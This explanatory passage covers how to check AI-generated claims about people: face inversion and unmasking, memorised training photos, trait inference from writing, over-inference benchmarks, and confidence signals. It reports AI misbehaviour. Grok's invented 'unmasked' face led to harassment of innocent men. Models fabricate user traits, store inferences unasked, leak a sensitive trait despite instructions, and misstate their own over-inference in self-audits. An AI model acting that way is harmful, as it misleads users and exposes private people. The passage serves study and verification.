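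### Tests with human judges

People don't share a classifier's blind spots, but a test with human judges still needs a baseline. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a small test with human judges in *DiffMI*.

The attack starts from a stolen *embedding*, which is richer evidence than a name. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers computed from a photograph. Many face-recognition systems store one for each user and treat two pictures as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. The attacker compares the stolen embedding with those of 1,000 generated faces, picks the three closest faces and adjusts them in turn until one has nearly the same embedding. The attacker stops before the match is perfect, because further changes would fit the quirks of one recognition system and no longer improve the likeness.

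The person does not have to be in any model's training data, so a successful reconstruction here is an inference from evidence. In one test set, only eight of the 100 people also appeared in the generator's training pictures.

Wang and colleagues compared the reconstructions with other photographs of the same people. When they attacked PartialFace, a system designed to resist inversion, three other recognition systems accepted 75%, 78% and 85% of these pairs as matches. The paper's average of 84% is higher because it includes PartialFace itself. Misleading patterns can transfer between models, so the faces may not look right to people even when several recognition systems accept them.

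Ten participants looked at reconstructions beside photographs of the target and said whether both showed the same person. They said yes 71.5% of the time. But the paper reports no pairs of different people, so a participant who always said yes would have scored 100%.

In the other task, a line-up, participants chose which of three people matched the reconstruction. The researchers picked wrong candidates who looked somewhat like the target. About 81% of the choices were correct, versus 33% for guessing, so the reconstructions clearly carried information about the people. But for any single face, a correct choice has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4 (0.81 / 0.33). A line-up of 20 would allow a ratio of up to 20.

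The test had only ten participants and covered only 20 faces per question. Ho and colleagues' panel had only four people, but they judged failed reconstructions as well as successful ones, so their judgments could reveal false acceptances. A good test would include failed reconstructions and use a large line-up.

### Copies of real training photographs

Image generators sometimes reproduce a photograph from their training data. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They generated 500 pictures for each caption and found about 100 near-exact copies, many of them photographs of people. Later that year, Ryan Webster extracted training pictures with far fewer attempts. Webster also found partial copies, in which most of a training picture reappears but some details vary. Newer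 generators still produced these partial copies after developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

A copied training photograph is much easier to confirm than a face reconstructed by model inversion. The copy repeats accidental details that nobody could guess from a caption, such as the folds of a shirt or a sign in the background, and these are strong evidence of memorisation. An inverted face has few such details because the search accepts any picture that the model links to the person, whether or not it matches the original photograph.

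When the original picture isn't available for comparison, repetition is a useful clue to memorisation. Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture from different random starting points, since newly generated pictures usually vary. Repetition doesn't show that the caption named the right person or that the picture is private, since a famous portrait can also come back every time.

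### Why a blurred face has many solutions

Sharpening software starts from a photograph, but a huge number of faces may fit that photograph. PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University released in 2020, turns a 16-by-16-pixel face into a 1,024-by-1,024 one. It searches the faces a generative model can produce for one that matches the small picture when shrunk. Each small pixel is roughly the average of 64 × 64, or 4,096, large ones. Those large pixels can take any values that keep the average the same, as long as the whole picture looks like a face.

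In June 2020, someone gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. When shrunk, that face closely matches the pixelated photograph, so PULSE had succeeded by its own measure. Other faces would also have matched, and the photograph had too little detail to determine which was right, so the result depended on which faces the generator tends to produce.

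By the data-processing inequality, sharpening a photograph can't by itself add information about the person in it. Any extra information has to come from another source, such as a second photograph or a generator that has memorised the person's face. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference picture and an identity embedding from true images of the person, because existing methods tend to invent faces when the enlargement is large. This could help restore an old family photograph, but it can't identify an unknown suspect, because the user would have to know who the suspect was to choose the reference.

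Studies disagree about whether sharpening helps recognition. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that sharpening raised a face recognition system's accuracy on degraded images by 55.4 percentage points. But when Amped Software (2022), a maker of forensic software, asked more than 130 people to recognise 30 celebrities from very small pictures, AI sharpening gave no considerable advantage over simple enlargement.

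Both results are compatible with the inequality. A recognition system that learned from clear photographs may make poor use of a blurred one, and sharpening can put the remaining information into a form the system handles better. The benefit depends on how much information is left and what the sharpening software is tuned for. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that tuning such software for standard measures of picture quality can distort identity.

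*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), forensic guidance on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example of harm from sharpening a surveillance image. A search with the original image returned the right man, though with a low score, but a search with the sharpened image did not return him. The guidance allows examiners to use such tools with extreme caution, but requires them to compare any candidate with the unedited image.

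### The Minneapolis pictures

On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in bystanders' videos. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), users of X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and a picture of a bare-faced man and the name Steve Grove were circulating within hours.

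At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. One, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He told Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account during the episode and rejected his appeal. The other, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, received thousands of hostile posts, including one calling for people to find his address, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2026). News organisations later identified the agent as a different man.

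How the name became attached to the picture is less certain. Cooper and Farid (2026) state in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* that a reverse image search with the generated face led to the publisher. NPR called the origin of the name unclear at the time, and according to Misbar, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher only that such a search was likely. Tuquero notes that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the generated pictures, which is consistent with a reverse image search but does not prove there was one.

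If the agent's mouth had been different, Grok would have received practically the same image of a masked face and generated a mouth from the same range. Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat, an online investigations group, explained in CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) that the tool fills in missing parts from other people's faces. Farid told the Associated Press in Goldin's *FACT FOCUS* (2026) that no technique could accurately reconstruct a face with half of it hidden.

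After a second fatal shooting in Minneapolis that month, the US government released a photograph of a gun it had taken from Alex Pretti, the man who died. Online users sharpened blurry video to compare with the photograph. According to CP24, the tools produced crisp pictures of a weapon that didn't match the one in the photograph.

#### Measuring how well unmasking works

After the false identification, Cooper and Farid tested unmasking on a larger scale. They removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete them. Grok completed 80. A recognition system scored the similarity between each result and the original on a scale from −1 to 1. Pairs of photographs of the same person averaged 0.71, and pairs showing different people averaged 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini, even though their upper halves came from the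 original photographs.

They also had ChatGPT and Gemini unmask photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with official portraits. The outcome depends on how strict the recognition system is. The last column below is calculated for a search through a million strangers.

| Chance that two strangers match | Senators missed, by system | Strangers matched per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6–8% | 10,000 |
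| 1 in 10,000 | 23–29% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 45–52% | 1 |

At the loosest setting, more than nine in ten unmasked faces match the right senator, so the pictures carry information. But a database search at that setting would also return about 10,000 strangers. At the strictest setting, the search would return one stranger on average and miss the right person about half the time. If the right person weren't in the database, every match would be wrong.

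The study doesn't report how well the masked photographs match the portraits on their own, so the invented mouths and chins may contribute nothing to the matches. It also sets the match thresholds using real faces and doesn't measure how often a generated face matches the wrong person, as happened in Minneapolis. Because senators are famous, a generator may have memorised some of their faces, which would make unmasking look more accurate than it is for an unknown agent.

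Results also changed from one attempt to the next. When ChatGPT unmasked the same photograph of one senator 100 times, the similarity to the senator's portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Judging from the study's averages, the strictest threshold was around 0.42, so roughly half the attempts would count as matches. Which senators were easy to unmask also depended largely on the model, with a squared correlation of 0.18 between ChatGPT's and Gemini's scores.

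False detail can also make people doubt a correct identification. Cooper and Farid write that after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, social media users questioned whether police had arrested the right man because his mugshot didn't match a widely shared surveillance photograph. Someone had used AI to sharpen that photograph, and most of the resulting face was fabricated.

### Checks for a generated face

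These checks need only the original material and access to a few image tools.

1. Find the original image and note what it shows. Treat every other feature as a guess until something supports it.
2. Run the tool at least 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that start its random choices, and repeat this with at least two other generators. If the chin is square in some pictures and round in others, the evidence doesn't settle its shape.
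3. Do the same with photographs of other people who have a similar mask or blur. A feature that appears for them too probably comes from the generators' habits. Keep only features that persist for this person and not for the others.
4. Put the suspected person in a line-up with 19 similar faces, and ask people who don't know the case to pick a match or say there is none. A guess would be right at most 5% of the time. For a face from model inversion, don't replace this step with a second classifier trained on the same people.
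5. Find out how the suspected person came up. If someone found him by searching with the generated face, he will do well in the line-up because the search selected him for his resemblance to it. In that case, compare him only with the original image, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as where he was at the time.

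## Checking inferences drawn from what a person wrote

A chatbot can correctly infer a fact about a person that the person never stated and that no training document contains. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum comment about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered that the writer came from Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is especially common. It drew this inference by combining the comment with general knowledge about hook turns from its training data.

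Several weak clues can together support an inference as well as one strong clue. Suppose a forum user mentions a hook turn in one comment and complains about a crowded tram in another, without naming a city in either. If 1 in 200 users lives in Melbourne, and Melbourne users are 300 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn, the first comment raises the odds that this user lives there from 1:199 to 300:199, a probability of about 60%. If Melbourne users are also ten times as likely to complain about a crowded tram, the second comment raises the probability to about 94%, provided that the two clues are independent.

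### How accurate these inferences are

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of whether general-purpose language models can infer personal traits from what people write. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models to guess eight traits, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the reference answer 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex.

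The researchers wrote the reference answers by reading the profiles themselves, and kept only the answers they were at least "quite certain" of. The 85.5% therefore measures the model's agreement with careful human readers, and a joke or a lie in the comments could have misled both. They kept 1,066 of a possible 4,160 answers (eight for each person), so the test mostly left out traits that the comments didn't reveal.

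First guesses are the better measure of accuracy, because three guesses cover most of the options for a trait like relationship status. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 95.2% with three guesses, and *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 76.5% to 94.3%, in 240 synthetic conversations.

The best comparison with the truth comes from people who reported their own details. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that openly stated traits such as age or gender, and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Their detailed results imply these accuracies:

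| Trait | Always naming the commonest value | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% |

Country was the easiest to infer, partly because messages in Portuguese point to Brazil. For age, a much simpler statistical model did almost as well as Llama, with an F1 score of 0.48 compared with 0.51. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of cases of each value that it finds.

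The errors were uneven across groups. Llama labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It was only about twice as likely to answer "male" for a man as for a woman (89% against 46%), so that answer is weak evidence that someone is a man. The answer "female" is stronger evidence, because it was about six times as likely for a woman as for a man. The model's explanations often treated technical questions as a sign of being male and fluent English as a sign of living in the United States.

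Newer models do well on other tests, but the answers in these tests were checked less reliably. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that divides profiling among four AI agents. Using GPT-5, it got 89% to 91% of details right for three groups of Twitter users. The researchers checked the details of academics and doctoral students against public web pages. For public figures, they relied on GPT-4's knowledge of the person. GPT-5 may have recognised some of these people even with their names masked, in which case some of its correct answers could be memorised. For Reddit users, two of the researchers judged the details themselves, with no outside check.

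Du and colleagues also report that AutoProfiler beat a single direct prompt on every trait in SynthPAI, a set of synthetic profiles. But when Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, ran both methods with GPT-4o on SynthPAI profiles, the direct prompt got 88.7% right and AutoProfiler 88.3%. The direct prompt also got 92.1% right on the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users, judged by labels the users had chosen for themselves. A profiler apparently needs little more than a capable model and enough posts.

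### Claims that go beyond the evidence

All these studies asked about traits for which a reference answer existed. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, instead counted the claims models make about a person from very little information. Their test, MirageBench, uses 150 invented people with 15 traits each. The model receives three facts about a person, for example that he works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee. It then writes a dating profile, a weekend itinerary or a letter of recommendation, picks a birthday gift, or describes the person's home or biggest source of stress.

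A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses of 12 models into 143,616 claims and gave each claim one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a revealed fact | Enjoys rock climbing, for someone who said so | 26% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Might be a night owl, for someone watching anime at 4 a.m. | 33% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group association | Has a modern, functional flat, for a software engineer | 11% |
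| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | Wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure, for a climber with a cat | 31% |

Sun and colleagues use "over-inference" for claims about a user that the supplied evidence does not support, and they count claims labelled "stereotype" or "fabricated" as over-inference. Rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. The "fabricated" label was about three times as common as "stereotype", but it also covers some guesses that would be true of many people, such as that a user's home has "a few plants".

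The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 27.0% for the gift, 28.5% for the dating profile, 38.7% for the itinerary, 39.8% for the source of stress, 48.2% for the letter and 57.8% for the home (the paper's abstract gives 59%, which doesn't match its detailed results). The prompt about the home asks what the model *thinks* it looks like, so the user is requesting a guess, and a convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements that the three facts don't contain. Without these two tasks, the overall rate would fall from 41.8% to about 34%. The scoring is also strict. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that the user is planning a trip counts as fabricated, because the three facts don't mention one.

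The labels rate the evidence for a claim, not its truth, so the 41.6% is not an error rate. The claim that the engineer has a modern, functional flat is a stereotype even if it is true. The anime fan may normally be asleep by ten, which would make a "reasonable" claim false.

The labels look fairly reliable. One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge on 95% of them about whether the claim was over-inference. The person was slightly stricter than the judge, and if the same pattern held for all the claims, the mean rate would be about 45%.

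#### People who defy stereotypes

Sun and colleagues designed 50 of the invented people to fit a common stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 50 to defy one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The remaining 50 are neutral. Over-inference was 44.8% for people who fit a stereotype, 37.0% for those who defy one and 43.9% for the neutral group. All 12 models over-inferred less about people who defy a stereotype than about people who fit one.

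About five points of the eight-point difference between those groups came from fewer stereotyped claims, which suggests that an unexpected fact can stop a model from relying on a group association. But the neutral group's rate was almost as high as the stereotypical group's, so fitting a stereotype made little difference. The revealed facts also differed between groups, and a fact like a 500-pound deadlift may give a model more to write about, so that it invents less.

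#### Build-up in a chatbot's memory

An unsupported claim can last much longer if the software stores it. In a pilot with two of the invented people, Sun and colleagues gave each model eight messages, one at a time, and had it update a stored profile after each. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred traits after the first message to 125 after the eighth. The model dropped only 0.4% of its entries from one round to the next. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for the first time.

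Nine of the 12 models added traits at a nearly constant rate. GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of its entries each round and ended with about as many as it started with.

We can infer little about ordinary use from these numbers, because two people are too few to generalize from and the models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The pilot also counted inferred traits without checking which had support. Each new message added evidence, so some of the 125 may be sound.

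However, real chatbots do store inferences without being asked. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined ChatGPT's memory entries in the same 1,057 donated histories. For over 95% of the entries, the user's preceding message contained no request to remember anything. They also report that passing mentions of symptoms became lasting diagnoses in the stored profile. A stored note may be a guess, so anyone checking a claim that rests on one should look for the original message.

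#### Models' audits of their own claims

Sun and colleagues also had each model label the claims in its own responses. These self-audits were moderately good at distinguishing responses that the judge rated high in over-inference from those it rated low. AUROC here is the chance that a high-rated response gets a worse self-audit than a low-rated one from the same model. Random guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, and eight reached at least 0.75. The test compared whole responses, so it doesn't show that a model can identify which claims in a response are unsupported.

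The audits were misleading for comparing models. Qwen3-8B had the lowest self-reported rate of over-inference, 13.0%, but the highest rate according to the judge, 48.7%. For GPT-5.5, the self-reported rate was 46.4% and the judge's was 38.5%. Across the 12 models, those with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher rates according to the judge (rank correlation −0.60), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Models probably differ in how strictly they apply the labels, so a low self-reported rate is no reason to trust a model more.

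### Why accurate inference and frequent invention are compatible

Models infer traits with 85% accuracy but also go beyond the evidence in about 42% of their claims. These figures are compatible because the profiling studies score answers where evidence usually exists, while MirageBench counts every claim a model makes, including claims the evidence can't settle.

Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about the Melbourne driver. Four correctly identify traits that her comments reveal. The other six describe her flat and her taste in music, which she has never mentioned. The chatbot would score 100% in a profiling study and have an over-inference rate of 60% in MirageBench.

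Neither percentage can tell her whether a particular claim has support. For that, she has to test the claim against her own words.

### Removing and swapping the evidence

When a claim seems to come from someone's messages, we can apply the counterfactual test by changing the messages:

1. Ask the model which words support the claim, and look for other clues yourself.
2. Remove those words from a copy of the messages and ask again in a new conversation, with memory and web search off.
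3. Put hints that point to a different answer in their place, and ask again.
4. As a control, remove a similar amount of unrelated text.
5. Run every version, including the original, about 20 times, because answers vary by chance.

The reason the model gives in the first step needs checking, because it is also generated text and may have had no effect on the answer, however plausible it sounds. Khan and colleagues tested this with a profiler that cites the posts behind each prediction. They took correct predictions for 30 Reddit users, deleted the cited posts and ran the profiler again. It still got 73.3% right, compared with 88.3% after they deleted the same number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, but most predictions stayed correct without them. Other posts may have contained the same clues, or the cited posts may not have been the main cause of those predictions.

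In one synthetic case, the profiler cited posts about budgeting, part-time work and student life as evidence of a low income. Its answer stayed "low" when Khan and colleagues removed random posts, but changed to "medium" when they removed the cited ones. That is good evidence that the cited posts affected the prediction.

The removal step is easy to get wrong. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people in the United States to rewrite short texts so that a model could no longer infer a given trait, and only 28% of the rewrites worked. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Changing "hook turn" to "turning right from the left lane", for example, keeps the clue. Making the text vaguer worked better. Automatic masking is not enough either. Staab and colleagues used commercial software to remove place names and other identifying details, and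 GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

Removing the clues also shows little when a trait has only a few possible values. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that a model can still name a gender or an income level after someone has edited out the clues. Its answer may then be a guess based on the general population that happens to match the earlier inference. Swapping the clues is more informative in such cases.

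Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the removal step in *InferPriv*, a test where the truth was known. They gave AI assistants the stored memories of invented users and had them answer routine messages, such as a request for hotel preferences. Some versions of the memory included records of a sensitive trait, such as receipts for insulin, and others left them out. A second model then read only the reply and guessed the user's private traits. When instructed not to overshare, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol never named the trait, but its replies still revealed it through requests for carbohydrate counts or a refrigerator for medication. The second model's three guesses included the right trait 25.2 percentage points more often when the memory contained the sensitive records than when it didn't. This is a worst-case figure, because a case counted as a leak if any one of five replies revealed the trait.

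The results of removing and swapping are best read together:

| Clues removed | Clues swapped | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer disappears | Answer follows the new clues | The claim came from those words |
| Answer stays | Answer follows the new clues | Those words can produce the claim, but other clues or a common default also lead to it |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | The claim came from elsewhere, such as a missed clue, training data or a population guess |
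| Answer disappears | Answer doesn't follow | The new clues are too weak, so try others |

A model's answer can depend on what a person wrote without being well supported by it. Suppose a chatbot refers to a woman as "he" when she asks about Linux, but switches to "she" when those questions are replaced with ones about knitting. The switch shows that her questions caused the answer. But many women use Linux, so "he" was a guess based on who usually shares her interests. A clue counts as evidence only if it is much more common among people for whom the claim is true than among others.

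#### A home city

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for restaurant ideas and it replies, "Since you live in Melbourne". She has never named her city. Asked for its reason, the chatbot cites her complaint about a hook turn. Looking through her messages, she also finds a crowded tram and a ticket to the footy. She tests five versions of the messages, 20 times each, and gets these (invented) results:

| Version | Melbourne | Other answers |
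|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 19 | 1 Sydney |
| Unrelated sentence removed | 19 | 1 none |
| Hook turn removed | 13 | 4 Sydney, 3 none |
| All three clues removed | 1 | 11 Sydney, 8 none |
| All three swapped for Chicago clues | 0 | 18 Chicago, 2 none |

The chatbot inferred Melbourne from her messages. Its stated reason was incomplete, because the tram and the footy were usually enough without the hook turn. If she had stopped after removing the hook turn, she might have wrongly concluded that the chatbot had learned her city from somewhere else. The chatbot answered Sydney 11 times, which suggests that her spelling or slang still points to Australia.

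If the chatbot had kept answering Melbourne after the swap, she would need to look for another source for that answer. The service might pass her approximate location to the model, for example, or she might have missed a clue. If her name appears in the messages, the model could also have memorised her city, which she could check with a matched comparison.

The test shows where the answer came from, but not that it is true. A hook turn on her commute is good evidence that she drives in Melbourne, but she could still live in Geelong, an hour away.

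## What the model's own confidence shows

Four signals of a model's confidence can help find errors: the probability of each token, the agreement between repeated answers, the confidence the model states when asked, and activity inside the network. But high confidence doesn't reveal a claim's origin, because a model can be as confident in a guess about Norwegians in general as in a fact about one particular Norwegian. Confidence therefore can't replace swapping clues and testing invented people, even though those checks take dozens of questions.

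### Token probability

A model that gives "3 July" a probability of 90% as Anna Berg's birthday is more confident in that date than one that gives it 5%. Confidence is harder to measure over whole sentences because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model answers "3 July" 40% of the time, "July 3rd" 35% of the time and "She was born on 3 July" 25% of the time. The entropy over these wordings is 1.56 bits, which looks like doubt even though the date is the same in every answer.

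Because later details tend to fit earlier ones, a high probability for Holmen's 21-year sentence may mean only that it suits the murder story.

Many chatbots don't reveal these probabilities. An easy workaround is to have a different, open model score the text. As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the second model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the answer. This is a serious flaw when the text is about a private person, because a page about Anna Berg may be in one model's training data but not the other's.

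### Agreement between repeated answers

A better method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the meaning of the answer changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in Nature, turned this into a score. Their target is what they call *confabulations*, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method has three steps:

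1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the usual randomness. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The result is the *semantic entropy*:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. If the chatbot's probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

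Suppose we ask a model for Anna Berg's birthday ten times and get ten different days. Each answer forms its own group, so the semantic entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the highest score that ten answers can produce. The method rightly flags the birthday as unreliable. A model picking days at random would give ten different ones about 88% of the time, so invented birthdays would usually produce this score.

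Suppose we ask a model ten times for the first language of a man with a Norwegian name who grew up in Texas speaking English. The answers are "Norwegian", "His first language is Norwegian" and eight more variations on that. These all mean the same thing, so they form one group with a semantic entropy of zero, the best possible score, even though the claim is false.

The ten answers come from one model and one prompt and differ only in their random choices, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If the man's name makes "Norwegian" overwhelmingly probable, every sample will repeat the same guess. Repeated sampling therefore catches arbitrary invention but misses a stable guess based on population, which would score zero, as would a memorised fact or a sound inference from the user's messages.

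A model may also repeat some fabrications consistently. According to noyb, other users' accounts could reproduce the murder story about Holmen. If so, asking the model repeatedly might have produced the same story each time, and low semantic entropy would have made it look reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as those learned from false training data. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, however, treats low semantic entropy as suggesting "factual grounding", but the Texas example contradicts this.

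The grouping can also make a model look uncertain when it isn't. When Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different meanings. If five of ten answers gave Anna's year of birth and five gave her full date of birth, the score would be 1 bit even if all ten were correct.

#### The test on biographies

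Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers judged 45 of the 150 factual claims in the biographies (30%) to be wrong.

The researchers tested each claim separately rather than regenerating the whole biography, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their career. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", they set the uncertainty to its maximum.

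This method separated true claims from false ones substantially better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The main source of error was questions that missed the point of the claim.

The researchers tested six open models, including Llama 2, on shorter questions about general topics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. A score of 0.79 is high enough to help decide which claims to check first, but too low to determine whether a particular claim is true.

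These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and 21 biographies are a small sample. The method works best when most errors are arbitrary. As models improve, their remaining errors could be more consistent, in which case semantic entropy would miss more of them.

#### Later versions

Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state. On Llama 2 7B, the classifier was less accurate than methods that need ten times as much computation. Such estimates still miss stable guesses, because semantic entropy itself misses them.

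*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims. It takes 25 fresh answers, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy across those three groups. This formula can miss a fabrication. If the claim is that Anna was born on 3 July and all 25 fresh answers name other days, every answer contradicts the claim. They all fall into one group, so the entropy is zero and the invented birthday would pass. This version therefore also needs a check of how many answers contradict the claim.

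### Stated confidence

The simplest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Semantic entropy clearly beat this method on the biographies. In a more elaborate version, called P(True), the model is given a list of its own sampled answers and asked whether a particular one is true. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) did slightly better than semantic entropy after they discarded the 20% of biographical claims that each method rated most doubtful. P(True) was worse overall, but it seemed to improve with model size, so it may do better with current models.

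Asking a model for the evidence behind a claim has similar problems, as the models' audits of their own claims about users showed. A stated confidence of 90% is meaningful only if claims with that rating are right about 90% of the time. Someone asking about a private person has no record of how often such claims were right.

### Signals for familiar names

Before a model writes anything, its internal state may indicate whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

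At each token, the state of a network layer is a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites this list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. The researchers scored each feature by how much its frequency of activation differed between known and unknown items. One of the features that best separated the two was active for names such as LeBron James. Another was active for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features separated known from unknown films, cities and songs.

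This alone doesn't show that the features affect the answer, so the researchers changed them directly. If x is the internal state and d is the direction that corresponds to a feature, then

x_new = x + α d

strengthens that feature by an amount α and leaves the prompt as it was. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown items and compared how often it declined to answer:

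| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the unknown-name feature | It declined almost every question |
| Remove that feature's direction from the model's weights | It declined far fewer questions |
| Strengthen the known-name feature | It declined slightly fewer questions |

In individual examples, the first change made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The added numbers were roughly twice the size of the model's internal state, and the effects were weaker in two larger models. The experiments show that these features can control whether a model answers, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

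In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They reported that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppress that default. When they artificially activated those features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

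Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but that familiarity didn't give the model the fact. The same gap can occur in the Gemma study, which labeled a player "known" if the model got two facts about him right, even if it had no information about his birthday. Private people who share a celebrity's name may be at particular risk, because their name could suppress the refusal even though the model has no information about them.

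Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each item. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items, and changing the features shifted the answer only slightly. So a model can contain a fairly good signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer that it knows the person.

Another feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, predicted whether an answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. That test left out the basketball players because the model declined nearly all the questions about them, so it gives no direct evidence about people. Reading such features also requires access to a model's internals, which ChatGPT users don't have.

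### How often models state false facts about people

Published error rates can at least suggest how much to trust a confident answer, provided that they count wrong answers and refusals separately. PersonQA, an OpenAI test, asks about people and compares the answers with public facts. Anand, writing for the AI monitoring company AIMon, lists these results from OpenAI's documents:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
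|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that every response that was neither right nor wrong was a refusal. The models probably couldn't search the web. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got only 20% right and 79% wrong, which would be very poor for a model that could look things up.

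Both models are old, and newer documents make it hard to update the figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests for hallucinations using ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, rather than PersonQA. It finds that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The conversations also cover all subjects, not just people.

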